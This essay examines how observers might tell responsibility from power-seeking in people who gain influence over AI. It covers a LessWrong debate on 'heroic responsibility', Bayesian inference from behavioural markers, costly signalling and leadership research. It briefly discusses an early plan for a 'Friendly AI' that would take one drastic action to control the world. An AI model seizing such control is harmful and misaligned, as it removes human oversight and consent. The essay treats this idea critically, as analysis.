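# Telling responsibility from power-seeking in people who gain influence over AI and other high-stakes technologies

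## The question and the terms it uses

A small number of people decide how the most capable AI systems get built, and small groups have held similar influence over other dangerous technologies. Some people in these positions want a particular problem handled well, while others want the influence, money or standing that come with the role. Both tend to say they are acting out of responsibility. This makes their own explanations weak evidence, so observers have proposed looking at their behaviour instead. Psychologists, political scientists and historians have studied parts of the question of how to tell these motives apart. People who work on AI safety (the effort to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm) now argue about it in relation to particular companies.

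### The exchange on LessWrong

The question took its present form on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in AI safety debates, posted a reassessment of "heroic responsibility" there. The phrase comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI. It means, roughly, that a person is responsible for the outcome, whatever their assigned role.

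Dai started from another user's point that if many people take heroic responsibility for their own values, a few with destructive values could ruin things for the rest, because destroying is easier than helping. He extended the worry to people with biased beliefs, since a bias often serves the interests of whoever has it. Several AI laboratories are racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), and he thought they were forcing that change on humanity without consent or political legitimacy, while their leaders thought or said that saving the world justified it. He suspected that heroic responsibility, or a similar idea reached without reading Yudkowsky, was contributing to the race. It also seemed to him to justify a chief executive in fighting a board that stood in the way of the mission. He wrote that the idea might make sense if overcoming bias were easy, but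 it is hard and few people seriously try, so spreading the idea is itself irresponsible.

Another participant objected that you could make the same argument against rationality, which also helps people with bad values, and that bad people will ignore the warning anyway. Dai answered that he had not been addressing bad people. He thought heroic responsibility was damaging the imperfect ways societies already have of containing destructive values and biased beliefs.

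A different commenter disputed the diagnosis, arguing that most people with a lot of power are seeking global influence, not taking heroic responsibility for the world. They went on to judge several company leaders by which desire seemed to come first. The commenter wanted more people to take full responsibility for the largest thing they can manage, but thought "pull the biggest lever you can" was a separate and much worse rule, because people who grab power can lose their sanity.

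Dai replied by asking how an observer could tell one motive from the other, and whether the distinction matters much for the outcome if power corrupts most people, whatever they first intended.

Dai also pointed out that Yudkowsky, who wrote about heroic responsibility, was the original proponent of building a "Friendly AI" that would take over the world and make it safe. If the concept is right and its author misapplied it, someone ought to work out what went wrong. Dai guessed that warnings would not help much, since the drive for status and power is deep-seated and has an evolutionary logic. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he counts the plan to race to a Friendly AI among Yudkowsky's lasting and harmful effects on the field, though he adds that Yudkowsky is now trying hard to change it.

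The commenter denied that power corrupts most people, naming Francis Bacon, James Watt and Stanislav Petrov as people with great influence whom it did not corrupt, and then listed behaviours that separate the two motives. The commenter said that building a general AI did not look like a route to power when Yudkowsky took it up, because nobody then saw it as a credible path to billions of dollars or great prestige. The commenter closed by doubting that any of this had addressed Dai's main concern, whether people will predictably misuse the idea. The exchange ended without agreement on what the listed behaviours are useful for.

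### The proposed markers

A marker is an observable behaviour that someone offers as evidence for one motive over the other. According to the commenter, a person whom responsibility motivates will often:

- stay recognisably in line with their earlier self, even as they grow and change;
- pass up many chances of power, prestige or money because such things don't interest them;
- give up power or prestige for ethical reasons;
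- keep working on a problem they care about long after most people would have dropped it.

A person who mainly seeks power will more readily:

- game the systems through which other people are rising honestly, including the ways a community decides who deserves credit;
- switch the issue they say they care about;
- follow whatever is fashionable, and pay closer attention to it;
- manoeuvre into working with whoever holds the power they want, whatever that person's ethics or competence.

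Most of the list follows from the idea that someone who cares about a problem won't swap it for a more rewarding one, while someone who cares about the reward will, because many problems yield much the same rewards. People who care about the reward therefore switch causes, follow fashion and court the powerful, while people who care about the problem persist with it and are indifferent to offers. The marker about ethical sacrifice also requires assuming that a person who takes responsibility for a problem accepts limits on how to solve it. Readers dispute whether heroic responsibility includes such limits.

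### Motive, power, selection and corruption

A motive, in this debate, is what a person wants influence for. A person with a responsibility-driven motive wants influence mainly so that a particular problem is handled well. A person with a power-seeking motive wants influence, status or wealth mainly for its own sake, whatever problem provides it. If a rival solved the problem completely and got all the credit, the first person would have what they wanted, perhaps with some regret, but the second would not. Both definitions include "mainly" because most people presumably have some of each motive, and the proportions could shift without their noticing.

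Power is the capacity to affect other people or the world. Legible power is power that everyone can recognise as such, for example high office, great wealth or running a large company. The commenter thought that people who want some part of the world to go well do not, by default, place themselves at the centre of legible power, and that it is easy to mistake a move toward legible power for real influence. Constrained power is control over a few well-specified things, such as one engineer's part of a missile-defence system, while unconstrained power, such as a billion dollars, can serve almost any purpose. The commenter expected people motivated by responsibility to end up with constrained power more often, because other power has little attraction for them.

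Dai's second question depends on the difference between two explanations of why powerful people might behave badly. A selection effect is a difference in conduct that arises because certain kinds of people seek or win power. A corruption effect is a worsening in a person's conduct caused by holding power.

The difference between selection and corruption affects how much screening can achieve, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 20 of every 100 people in a field have a power-seeking motive, that all of them would abuse a high position, and that 50 of every 100 leaders in the field do abuse theirs. This could be pure selection, in which power-seekers compete harder and win half of the top jobs, and nobody changes afterwards. Or the leaders could be a fair sample of the field, with 20 power-seekers in every 100, and another 30 could be corrupted once in office. An outsider who sees only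 the leaders' conduct cannot tell the two cases apart. But a perfect test of motive, applied before anyone took office, would have caught all 50 future abusers in the first case and only 20 in the second. Catching the other 30 would also require predicting which well-meaning people will change under power, and their present motives may reveal little about that.

### What heroic responsibility means

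LessWrong's reference entry *Heroic Responsibility* defines the term as responsibility for getting the job done no matter what, without shifting any of it onto others. The idea first appears in Yudkowsky's fan fiction novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, in the chapter LessWrong titles "Self Actualization Final, Responsibility". Other girls at the school are getting beaten up, and Hermione thinks she has done her duty by telling Professor McGonagall. Harry argues that telling a teacher does not make the teacher responsible, and that a heroine's job is unfinished until the girls are permanently safe. He tells her that "whatever happens, no matter what, it's always your fault", even if she followed the school rules, someone else was in charge, or she tried her best.

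Harry's opinions may not be Yudkowsky's. One LessWrong reader reports that Yudkowsky has often declined to vouch for his characters' opinions, except for the novel's statements about science and rationality and those of Godric Gryffindor. The passage is still the one people cite when they use the term, though they interpret it in different ways.

One disagreement is about whether heroic responsibility has to go beyond a person's own job. A later LessWrong post, also titled *Heroic Responsibility*, explained the idea through a business owner who must make sure that things get done. Several readers replied that this is ordinary responsibility for an owner, and that heroic responsibility means acting where nobody expects you to. One gave the example of E. D. Morel, a shipping-company employee in the 1890s, who noticed that his firm was sending guns and manacles to the Congo and bringing rubber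 back. Investigating this was not part of his job, but he made it his mission to expose the abuses behind the trade.

The scope of the duty also causes trouble. The world contains countless problems that nobody is going to solve, and one reader asked whether all of them become your job, which seems absurd. The usual answer in the *Heroic Responsibility* discussion is that you choose which problems to take on and then take full responsibility for those. This is reasonable, but it changes the original idea, because Harry's speech leaves Hermione little choice. Another reader found the idea toxic in a friendship with someone who threatened suicide and blamed them for not helping enough. When a reply asked whether responsibility still counts as heroic if somebody else presses it on you, a third reader pointed out that "always your fault" extends quite naturally to that case.

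The most important disagreement for judging motives is about ethical rules. Dai reads heroic responsibility as telling people to ignore norms that get in the way of the job. Its defenders say this gets the idea backwards. In the *Heroic Responsibility* discussion, one defender holds that a person must pursue the goal persistently and at every level, recognise when to give up, and do all this while staying within deontology (moral rules that hold even when breaking them would seem to produce a better result) and avoiding motivated reasoning. A defender in Dai's thread cited other fiction by Yudkowsky in which a character's moral rules still apply even when following them means failing.

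Harry's speech doesn't clearly support either side. Strictly, he claims that obeying the rules does not *complete* your duty, which is compatible with thinking that the rules bind. But he also says "no matter what" and "whatever it takes", and a reader who knows only this passage could easily conclude that breaking the rules is allowed. The defenders are probably right about Yudkowsky's considered view, since they can point to his other writing. Dai's complaint still applies, because he is worried about what people do with the idea once it spreads, and most of them will not have read that other writing.

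Whether heroic responsibility includes moral limits affects how to read the markers. If it does, breaking rules to stay in control counts against a claim to be acting responsibly. If it does not, a person might break the same rules out of complete devotion to the problem. An observer who took this for power-seeking would be mistaken about the motive but might still have good reason to be alarmed.

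### Three questions that the exchange runs together

Dai and the commenter moved quickly between the questions of what someone wants now, what that person will do once powerful, and whether good motives produce good results. The answer to one does not determine the others. A founder may sincerely want a problem solved, then change after ten years of deference and money. Another may keep the same motive but misunderstand the problem, and do more damage because of that sincerity. A vain person may do a great deal of good where institutions reward only good work.

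*Heroic responsibility is morally neutral*, a short essay on the same forum, illustrates the gap between motive and result with the examples of Martin Luther King and Osama bin Laden. Both men took up a cause without waiting for someone to assign it, and did what they thought it required. One reader replied that trying hard to do what seems right is still a sign of moral strength, even if it doesn't guarantee good results. The essay and the reply can both be correct, since the essay is about consequences and the reader is judging a person.

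Some people think the mindset has had poor consequences. In *Taking ethics seriously and enjoying the process*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum (a site for people who try to do as much good as they can), one participant who often adopts the mindset thought its track record was quite bad, even leaving aside the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Another saw no strong evidence that it does more harm than good, and cited examples of moral courage that turned out well. These impressions are weak evidence, because people remember the spectacular cases, good and bad.

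There is also a case for ignoring motives. Ben Pace, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks it is mostly better to punish people for their behaviour, often regardless of whether they seem selfish or altruistic inside. He adds that attachment to his own good intentions has sometimes distracted him when his behaviour was not that good. His view seems right for punishment. Deciding whom to trust with influence is harder because the conduct that matters has not happened yet. A judgement of motive is useful there only as far as it helps predict that conduct.

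Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the question. The theory of inference can show how much a given behaviour should change an observer's mind about what someone wants, especially when that person knows that others are watching. Psychological measures are meant to assess the wish for power more directly, and they become more useful when researchers follow the same people into later life. Experiments that assign power at random are the cleanest test of whether power corrupts, because ambition doesn't affect who gets it, but the power is usually small and brief. Field studies of people who seek office can reveal selection and can sometimes link motive to performance, although the people who win office differ from those who don't in many ways at once. Historical cases and the public record follow single careers and their consequences over decades. They can show that a pattern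 is possible, but they are a poor guide to how common it is, because whoever picks the cases already knows how they ended.

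## Inferring a motive from behaviour

The useful question about any behaviour is how probable it would be if the person had a responsibility-driven motive, compared with how probable it would be if they had a power-seeking one. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability when evidence comes in, is simplest when you write it in odds:

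odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

### One marker

Suppose that 30% of the people in line for influence in a hypothetical field are driven by responsibility and the other 70% are power-seekers. (Real people have mixed motives, but two types make the arithmetic easier to follow.) The starting odds that one of them is driven by responsibility are 3 to 7. Suppose also that responsibility-driven people decline prestigious posts half the time, and power-seekers decline them 20% of the time, because they sometimes have better options. The likelihood ratio is 50/20, or 2.5, so a refusal raises the odds to 7.5 to 7, a probability of about 52%.

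Out of 1,000 candidates, 300 are responsibility-driven and 700 are power-seekers. If 150 of the first group and 140 of the second refuse, the people who refuse are split almost evenly between the two types, even though responsibility-driven candidates are two and a half times as likely to refuse. The result also depends heavily on the share of candidates who are responsibility-driven to begin with. If that share were only 10%, a refusal would raise the probability that a candidate is responsibility-driven to about 22%.

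An observer learns less from an acceptance than from a refusal. In the example, 150 responsibility-driven people and 560 power-seekers accept, so an acceptance lowers the probability that a person is responsibility-driven from 30% to 21%. Accepting the job does not prove ambition, because half of the responsibility-driven people also accepted.

If power-seekers learn that observers admire refusals and start declining 40% of the time, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.25. A refusal then raises the probability that someone is responsibility-driven only from 30% to about 35%. Refusal loses most of its value as a marker even though responsibility-driven people behave as before.

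Nobody has measured these frequencies for people who run AI companies, so observers have to guess. If two people watch the same refusal, and one guesses that power-seekers decline 20% of the time while the other guesses 40%, they will reasonably put the chance that the person isn't a power-seeker at 52% and 35% respectively. Writing the numbers down shows them that they disagree about how power-seekers behave, which they could investigate, though it won't settle the disagreement by itself.

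### Several markers at once

Multiplying the ratios for several markers is valid only if the markers are independent within each type. Among power-seekers, for example, knowing that someone showed the first marker must not change the probability that they will show the second. If this condition holds, five markers with a ratio of 2 each give a combined ratio of 32, which would raise a 30% starting probability to 93%.

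Suppose the person who declined the post also turns down a large salary, and that 50% of responsibility-driven people and 20% of power-seekers would turn down the salary, the same rates as for the post. If the two refusals are independent within each group, their ratios multiply to 6.25, and the probability that the person is responsibility-driven rises to 73%. But the person may have declined both for the same reason, such as already being rich or disliking managing people. If everyone who declines the post also declines the salary, the second refusal adds no information and the probability stays at 52%. An intermediate case is more realistic. If 80% of the responsibility-driven people who declined the post also decline the salary, and 60% of the power-seekers who declined the post do, the second refusal has a ratio of 80/60 and the probability rises to about 59%.

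So the ratio for a second marker should be estimated among people who have already shown the first. The proposed markers probably overlap heavily, since most of them reflect the same attachment to a problem. A power-seeker who has read the list can also fake several of them together. If five markers provide only as much evidence as two independent ones, the 93% above falls to 63%.

### When a sacrifice is worth faking

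The obvious remedy is to look for behaviour that power-seekers would lose too much by copying. Economists call this a costly signal. The standard model comes from Spence (1973), who asked in *Job Market Signaling* how employers can learn anything from an applicant's education if they can't observe how productive the applicant will be.

In Spence's example, one group of workers is worth 1 to an employer and another is worth 2. A quantity *y* of education costs the less productive group *y* and the more productive group *y*/2, where the cost includes effort and unpleasantness as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a threshold *y\** of education, and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers skip the education if 1 is more than 2 − *y\**, so the threshold must be above 1. The more productive workers get it if 2 − *y\**/2 is more than 1, so the threshold must be below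 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 sorts the workers perfectly, even though education in this example does nothing to make them more productive. At a threshold of 0.8 everyone would get the education, and at 2.5 no one would.

The result depends on education being easier for the better workers. If it were equally hard for both groups, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

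The equivalent condition for motives is that a sacrifice separates power-seekers from responsibility-driven people only if it requires a power-seeker to give up more than the resulting trust is worth to them. It must also be small enough that responsibility-driven people will still make it. Suppose a power-seeker values a position at $50 billion, and visibly giving up $1 billion would raise their chance of getting it by ten percentage points. The expected benefit is $5 billion, so they would gain by making the sacrifice. To deter them, it would have to cost more than $5 billion.

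If the position were worth $5 billion, a power-seeker would gain only $0.5 billion from the same gesture and wouldn't make it. Larger stakes therefore make a given sacrifice weaker evidence. This makes leaders harder to judge in a field where the stakes are growing, because a sacrifice that would have been convincing ten years earlier may now be an ordinary investment.

Motives are also a harder case than Spence's in one respect. His two groups want the wage equally, but a power-seeker presumably wants the position more than a responsibility-driven person does, so the sacrifice is supposed to deter the person with the most to gain from making it. The exception is when the responsibility-driven person thinks that a great deal depends on their holding the position, and so may want it just as much.

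Two considerations weaken this conclusion. A person whose whole fortune is $1 billion won't value every dollar equally, and may not gamble all of it on a ten-point improvement. Also, if observers suspect that people are faking and trust them less as a result, there is less to gain from faking. In the example, faking stops being worthwhile once the sacrifice gains the person less than two percentage points. For this reason, sacrifices are probably still some evidence of motive, though weaker evidence than they appear to be.

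What the person gives up also matters. Money is easy to give up for someone who wants office. Giving up the office itself, with no way back and no equivalent waiting elsewhere, is much harder to explain as a way of getting it. Spence noted that a characteristic can work as a signal for some jobs and not for others. Similarly, giving up a fortune may be good evidence that a person doesn't care much about wealth, but little evidence of whether they want control.

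### How attention spoils a marker

People differ in one relevant way in Spence's model, but in two in *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019). Each person has a natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and a gaming ability, which is how easily they can push their behaviour above that level. Observers see only the resulting behaviour. As the stakes rise, they learn more from it about people's gaming ability and less about their natural action.

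In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, the same economists use a simple version:

observed action = natural action + (manipulability × weight that observers give the action × gaming ability)

Suppose that people vary equally in natural action and gaming ability, and that the two are unrelated. Natural differences then account for 80% of the variation an observer sees when the product of the two multipliers in front of gaming ability is 0.5. The share falls to 50% when the product is 1 and to 20% when it is 2. Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, describes the same effect informally.

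Frankel and Kartik show that a decision-maker should commit to giving behaviour less weight than the data seem to justify. In their example, someone who ignores gaming starts with a weight of 1. After people react and the decision-maker re-estimates, the weight might settle at 0.7. Committing to 0.6 would do better, even though people would then behave more honestly and the data would justify a weight of 0.75. A board choosing a chief executive could perhaps follow a rule like this, but competing investors and journalists mostly can't, because each of them gains by using all the available information.

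Frankel and Kartik call their model deliberately stylised, and they point out that gaming loses no information under Spence's conditions. How much gaming obscures people's motives therefore depends largely on whether they differ much in their skill at managing a reputation, separately from their motives. Such differences are very likely among people who have risen to the top of a competitive industry.

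*Muddled Information* also shows that revealing people's actions to more observers can make those actions less informative to those who were already watching. This is a reason to give more weight to old and obscure evidence. How somebody treated colleagues before there was money in the field is probably more informative than how they behave at a hearing, because they had less to gain from making a good impression.

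Watching someone for longer doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2020) models a principal who watches an agent's performance over time and can end the relationship, while the agent can secretly spend resources to improve the measured results. Too much transparency can slow the principal's learning, and as both sides become extremely patient, the signal becomes useless. This last result is a limiting case in a stylised model, and ambitious people are often impatient, but it is a reason not to assume that nobody could keep up an act for years.

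Small experiments give some evidence that people respond to an audience in this way. Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, studied people who could check what helping someone would cost them before deciding whether to help. Those who helped without checking were more trustworthy, although the evidence that observers trusted them more was mixed. Earlier work, which Engeler and Raihani set out to replicate, had found that people check the cost less often when others can see them deciding. Helping without checking is therefore a sign of trustworthiness, but people may also do it to impress an audience.

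Punishing wrongdoers was a less clear signal. In Engeler and Raihani's experiments, punishing without checking the cost did not identify the more trustworthy punishers. *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* reports that people spent more on both helping and punishing when someone was watching, with a larger effect for helping, and that they preferred helpers as partners. In *Why we don’t always punish*, people were more willing to trust someone who punished on another's behalf than a victim who punished. This fits the Bayesian picture, because a victim has revenge as an obvious alternative motive, and a behaviour with a good alternative explanation has a lower likelihood ratio. By the same logic, a company leader who denounces a rival's recklessness gives weaker evidence of concern than an outsider with nothing to gain. The sums in such games are tiny compared with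 control of a company, so the results support the direction of the effect but are little guide to its size.

### When both motives call for power

Responsibility and power-seeking often produce the same behaviour, which limits what can be inferred from it. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, argued on LessWrong that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that significantly increase its power. His examples included raising a lot of money, seeking influence in governments and companies, recruiting students, and trying to prevent the release of research or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system). He said this doesn't make the people selfish or their strategies wrong, and that getting anything done requires some of it. But outsiders find it hard to know how far to trust stated motives when those motives lead to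 the same actions as self-interest. He thought others therefore resist accumulations of power whatever the stated reason.

If 90% of power-seekers and 85% of responsibility-driven people in a field would raise as much money as they could, seeing someone do so reveals almost nothing about their motive. An observer who had put the probability that the person was responsibility-driven at 30% should lower it only to 29%.

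Some readers objected that Ngo's employer was seeking far more power than any safety group, and one said that much of the behaviour on his list was people trying to stop him and his colleagues. Ngo added a disclosure to the post. The objections are fair criticism of his choice of target, but they don't affect his argument, which he said also applies to AI companies. Others doubted his claim that AI safety is more power-seeking than most advocacy movements. One reader put environmental lobbying at over $30 million in 2023, against roughly $2 million for AI safety. Ngo based his claim on the AI safety community's focus on consequences, sense of urgency and concentration on elites, but none of these measures power-seeking, so the claim remains unproven.

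Another reader thought the term was too broad because it could cover someone who goes to a networking event hoping to get a job in housing policy. Ngo answered that going to one event is obviously not power-seeking, while pitching yourself to the most powerful people you can find at every opportunity obviously is. That seems right, but many cases fall between these two.

The most useful disagreement was over whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, had a plan to take over the world. Its idea was that a safe and powerful AI might take one drastic action to stop anyone from building a more dangerous one. One side said that designing a blueprint for somebody else to use is different from seeking power for yourself. The other replied that in its early years the institute had meant to build the AI itself. Ngo thought the dispute missed his point, because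 it is very hard to show credibly that you are accumulating power for good reasons, so the world's defences will apply to you either way.

He is probably right about how outsiders will react, but an observer who wants to know someone's motives can judge them a little better than that. Motives are hardest to infer when someone acquires money, staff and access, because nearly any ambitious project needs them. They are easier to infer when solving the problem and keeping power require different choices, for example when someone could hand the work to a more capable rival or accept an overseer with a real veto. A blueprint for others to use is better evidence of responsibility than a plan to be in charge, because a power-seeker gains less from it.

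Even these choices fail to separate the types when a responsibility-driven person believes that nobody else can be trusted with the job. Concern for the problem will lead that person to refuse to hand over control, just as a power-seeker would. In an addition to his post, Ngo wrote that thinking it is your job to *ensure* that things go well pushes you toward controlling other people, since they might otherwise spoil the plan. Heroic responsibility, if read as allowing no excuses, comes close to that attitude, so the people who take it most seriously may be the hardest to tell apart from power-seekers.

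### Motives that people hide from themselves

The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. Someone who believes a flattering story shows none of the strain of lying. Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson argued similarly that, in everyday life, people often act on selfish motives that they hide from themselves, while sincerely offering nobler ones.

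If this is even partly true, sincerity is poor evidence of motive. A founder may pass a thorough interview, and even keep a private diary full of concern for humanity, and still be seeking status. Private documents are better evidence than speeches because they have a smaller audience, but they can't reveal a motive that the writer hasn't noticed. People who use the markers on themselves can miss their own motives in the same way.

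Self-deception weakens evidence from conduct much less than it weakens people's own accounts of their motives. A hidden motive has to affect choices, or it would hardly matter. If someone keeps finding excellent reasons to pick whichever option brings more prestige, others can see the pattern whether or not that person believes the reasons. Costly signalling doesn't have to be deliberate either. Spence remarks that people who get an education needn't think of themselves as signalling, and a person might likewise give up money for reputation while feeling purely generous.

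Someone who sincerely thinks of themselves as responsible may keep promises and accept losses to preserve that self-image. Their motive might still count as power-seeking, but they would be safer to deal with than someone who only pretends to be responsible.

### Motives that change with power

Yudkowsky's evolutionary argument, which he published in 2008, raises a different difficulty. Suppose that an observer has judged someone's motive correctly. It may not last. The argument goes roughly like this:

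- Among our ancestors, those who gained power and used it for themselves and their children left more descendants.
- Nobody wins support by promising to exploit their position, and humans are imperfect liars.
- Evolution could therefore favour people who honestly believe that the current leaders are corrupt and that the good of the group requires replacing them.
- Once such people have power, they find it sweet, and keeping it starts to seem right.

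The young revolutionary's response to power in this story is already part of his psychology, but nothing has triggered it yet. He has no secret plan, so neither a perfect lie detector nor an accurate reading of his present motives would reveal it.

In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky argues that if you suspect you are running on "corrupted hardware", the feeling that seizing power would be altruistic may not be much evidence that it is. People with such minds would tend to feel this whether or not it was true. He recommends a flat rule against cheating to gain power for the good of the group, even when cheating appears to be for the best. He still justifies this rule by its consequences, because he thinks humans who keep it will do better than humans who decide case by case. This gives some support to those who say his idea of responsibility includes moral limits. It also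 suggests something to look for, since a person who accepts the argument should want binding rules in place before they feel any temptation.

Yudkowsky half-conceded that the evolutionary explanation might be a just-so story. He noted that hunter-gatherer bands resist letting one man get far above the rest, which makes the tribal-chief version doubtful. His direct evidence is an anecdote about a rush of pleasure at the thought of publishing a one-sided attack on a journalist. One reader observed that Hitler and Stalin lived without much of the personal indulgence that the theory predicts. Another argued that power is useful for almost any goal, so an intelligent being would want it without any special instinct, although wanting power over other people in particular does seem to need more explanation. A third suggested that some revolutionaries held murderous ideals all along and only later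 got the chance to act on them, in which case their motives never changed.

The argument shows how corruption could happen without any earlier sign of it, but not how common this is or how large the change would be. Yudkowsky did not think it was inevitable. He resisted his own temptation without much trouble, and he gave George Washington's refusal of a crown as an example of resisting a far larger one. One reader objected that he was treating people as too much alike, and that Silicon Valley gives power to a different sort of person than elections or the Chinese Communist Party do. If people differ in how they respond to power, how someone handled a small amount of it may help predict how they will handle more, but early behaviour will not help if everyone has the same dormant response.

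Suppose that in the invented field 40% of responsibility-driven people change for the worse once in office, that having earlier refused a prestigious post does not predict which of them will, and that power-seekers never improve. A candidate about whom an observer knows nothing then has an 18% chance of both starting and staying responsibility-driven. The chance is 31% for a candidate who once declined a prestigious post, back when power-seekers rarely did so. The marker is still useful, but even a perfect marker could not raise the chance above 60%, because it would not identify the 40% who change in office.

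## The proposed markers, one by one

Every marker on the list has other, ordinary explanations. An observer can sometimes rule these out by checking dates, finding out what alternatives the person had, or looking at how others behaved in the same position.

### Staying in line with an earlier self

Consistent values are an imperfect marker of responsibility. Someone who cares about a problem should still care when the rewards move elsewhere, while a power-seeker has to change their stated values to follow the rewards. But people can also be consistent because they are stubborn, because their followers would desert them if they changed, or because they have openly wanted to run things since school. A responsible person should also change their mind on learning that they were wrong, so an observer who treats every reversal as a bad sign will penalise people for correcting their mistakes.

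A reversal should count against a person only if it follows a reward and not new evidence. In AI, the two often come together. A result showing that a method works is a reason to expect powerful systems sooner, and it also attracts investors. If a critic of AI companies joins one a month after such a result, they may have concluded that the technology is coming anyway and that careful people should build it, or they may have joined for the salary.

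People who saw the same evidence but had nothing to gain are a useful comparison. Suppose ten of twenty similar critics get job offers, and eight of those ten change their minds, compared with three of the ten who get no offer. The evidence alone would probably have persuaded about three of the people with offers, so the offers account for roughly five of the eight changes of mind. The comparison doesn't show which five, and it may exaggerate the effect of the offers because companies prefer to recruit critics who are already wavering.

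An observer can count how many of a person's changes of mind helped their career. If honest changes were equally likely to help or hurt, the chance that at least nine out of ten would help is about 1%. But most successful careers go upwards anyway. If 70% of honest changes helped, the chance would be about 15%, and the same record would be much less suspicious.

A change of mind is better evidence of sincerity if it leaves the person worse off overall. Someone who leaves a campaign group for a company may lose friends but quadruple their salary. Their best defence against the suspicion that the offer changed their mind is a dated statement, made before any offer, of what would change it. Consistency is harder to fake when the earlier commitments were specific and other people kept copies, because a vague commitment, such as a wish to benefit humanity, is compatible with almost any career.

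### Declining prestige and money

A person who wants to solve a problem should be more likely than a power-seeker to turn down a title or a fortune that wouldn't help solve it. But people also refuse good offers because they are already rich, want to stay near their family or doubt they would succeed.

Someone who refuses an offer may also be holding out for a larger one. Suppose a post is worth $2 million to them, but accepting it would rule out a 20% chance of another worth $15 million. That chance has an expected value of $3 million, so even a purely ambitious person should refuse. The commenter who proposed the marker meant that these offers don't interest a responsible person, which is a narrower test than whether they refuse. An indifferent person refuses large offers as well as small ones and spends little time attracting them, while someone who is holding out will negotiate, collect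 rival bids and accept once the offer is big enough. The most useful facts are therefore the largest thing the person turned down and what they took next.

How the refusal became known also matters. In the invented figures from the discussion of Bayes' rule, 50% of responsibility-driven people and 20% of power-seekers decline a prestigious post. Suppose responsibility-driven people publicise 10% of their refusals, because they don't think them worth mentioning, while power-seekers publicise 60% of theirs. Then 5% of responsibility-driven people and 12% of power-seekers refuse and publicise it. Hearing about a refusal from the person who made it would lower the probability that they are responsibility-driven from 30% to about 15%, even though refusing is itself a good sign. The real figures could be less extreme, but a refusal that somebody else reveals is better evidence of responsibility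 than one the person publicises.

Choosing constrained power is a related behaviour with a similar weakness. Most people in narrow technical jobs never had the option of a billion dollars or a large company, so their jobs are weak evidence of what they would do if they had it. The choice is informative when someone who could have had broad control takes a narrow job because the problem requires it.

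### Giving up power for ethical reasons

Giving up power looks like the best marker on the list, because a power-seeker who does so loses what they most want. Its strength as evidence depends on whether the sacrifice was public, whether the person can undo it and whether it was a small loss for them.

Someone who makes a sacrifice in public earns admiration, which may make up for some of what they lose. A sacrifice is harder to explain as a bid for reputation if it was made in private and came to light years later through somebody else's papers. But publicity isn't always suspicious, because some ethical acts, such as resigning to warn people about a danger, can't work in private.

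Reversibility often depends on details that news reports omit. A founder who promises not to use her voting control still has it unless she transfers the votes to trustees she cannot dismiss. Someone who pledges to give away a fortune at the end of their life can use it until then.

When judging whether someone could easily afford a sacrifice, the amount they have left is usually more informative than the amount they gave up. *Cooperating to show that you care* distinguishes signals of intent from signals of ability, and its examples of signals of ability include a wealthy person's philanthropy, which signals wealth. Someone who gives away $1 billion of their $10 billion has shown that they had it to give, and the remaining $9 billion still gives them plenty of unconstrained power. An employee who forfeits most of their savings to leave has given up much less money but a much larger share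 of what they had.

Observers should also ask whether the sacrifice did any good. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* presents a model in which people judge someone's trustworthiness by whether they contribute to a shared project. A contribution earns trust because the giver gives something up, and it could earn the same trust if it helped nobody, since its benefit appears in none of the conditions that sustain the behaviour. This suggests a test: a person who cares about the problem should choose sacrifices that help with it, while someone who mainly wants trust should choose whichever is easiest to see. In the model, observers who are unsure of someone's loyalty can also demand displays of sacrifice even from people with legitimate excuses, so someone who declines to make a useless sacrifice may look worse than they are.

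Someone who resigns on principle may also have less admirable reasons, such as being about to lose their job anyway, wanting to avoid blame for a coming failure, or having a better position waiting. Contracts, private messages from before the announcement and the person's next two years of work can usually settle which of these applies. Staying in office is much weaker evidence of power-seeking than leaving is of responsibility, since a responsible person may sincerely think their successor would be worse.

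Research on leadership shows why a power-seeker would want to imitate sacrifice. Choi and Mai-Dalton (1999), in *The model of followers' responses to self-sacrificial leadership*, tested an account of why leaders make sacrifices and how followers respond. They define self-sacrificial leaders as those who give up or postpone personal interests and privileges for the good of the group, by taking on unwelcome tasks, forgoing rewards or declining to use their power. On this account, followers may see the leader as more charismatic and legitimate and want to return the favour, and these responses give the leader more influence.

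Later studies support much of this. *Leader Self-Sacrifice and Leadership Effectiveness* (van Knippenberg and van Knippenberg, 2005) reports a laboratory experiment in which followers of self-sacrificing leaders were more productive and rated the leaders as more effective, more charismatic and more committed to the group. The effects were larger when the leader was not typical of the group, perhaps because a typical member already seems to be on the group's side. A scenario experiment and two surveys gave mostly the same results.

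*Cooperation as a function of leader self‐sacrifice, trust, and identification* reports an experiment in which participants could contribute to a common pool, and a survey at a German multinational company. People cooperated more with self-sacrificing leaders, apparently because they trusted them more and identified more with the group. The paper recommends that organisations encourage this style of leadership, possibly by training managers in it. But if managers can be trained in self-sacrifice, it is a less reliable marker of responsibility, because people who don't care about the group can learn it too.

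The response also depends on the followers. *When does self-sacrificial leadership motivate prosocial behavior?* combines one laboratory study with three field studies, and finds that a leader's sacrifice is more strongly linked to cooperation among followers with a "prevention focus", roughly a concern with safety, duty and avoiding losses. A frightened public may therefore be unusually responsive to leaders who appear to sacrifice themselves.

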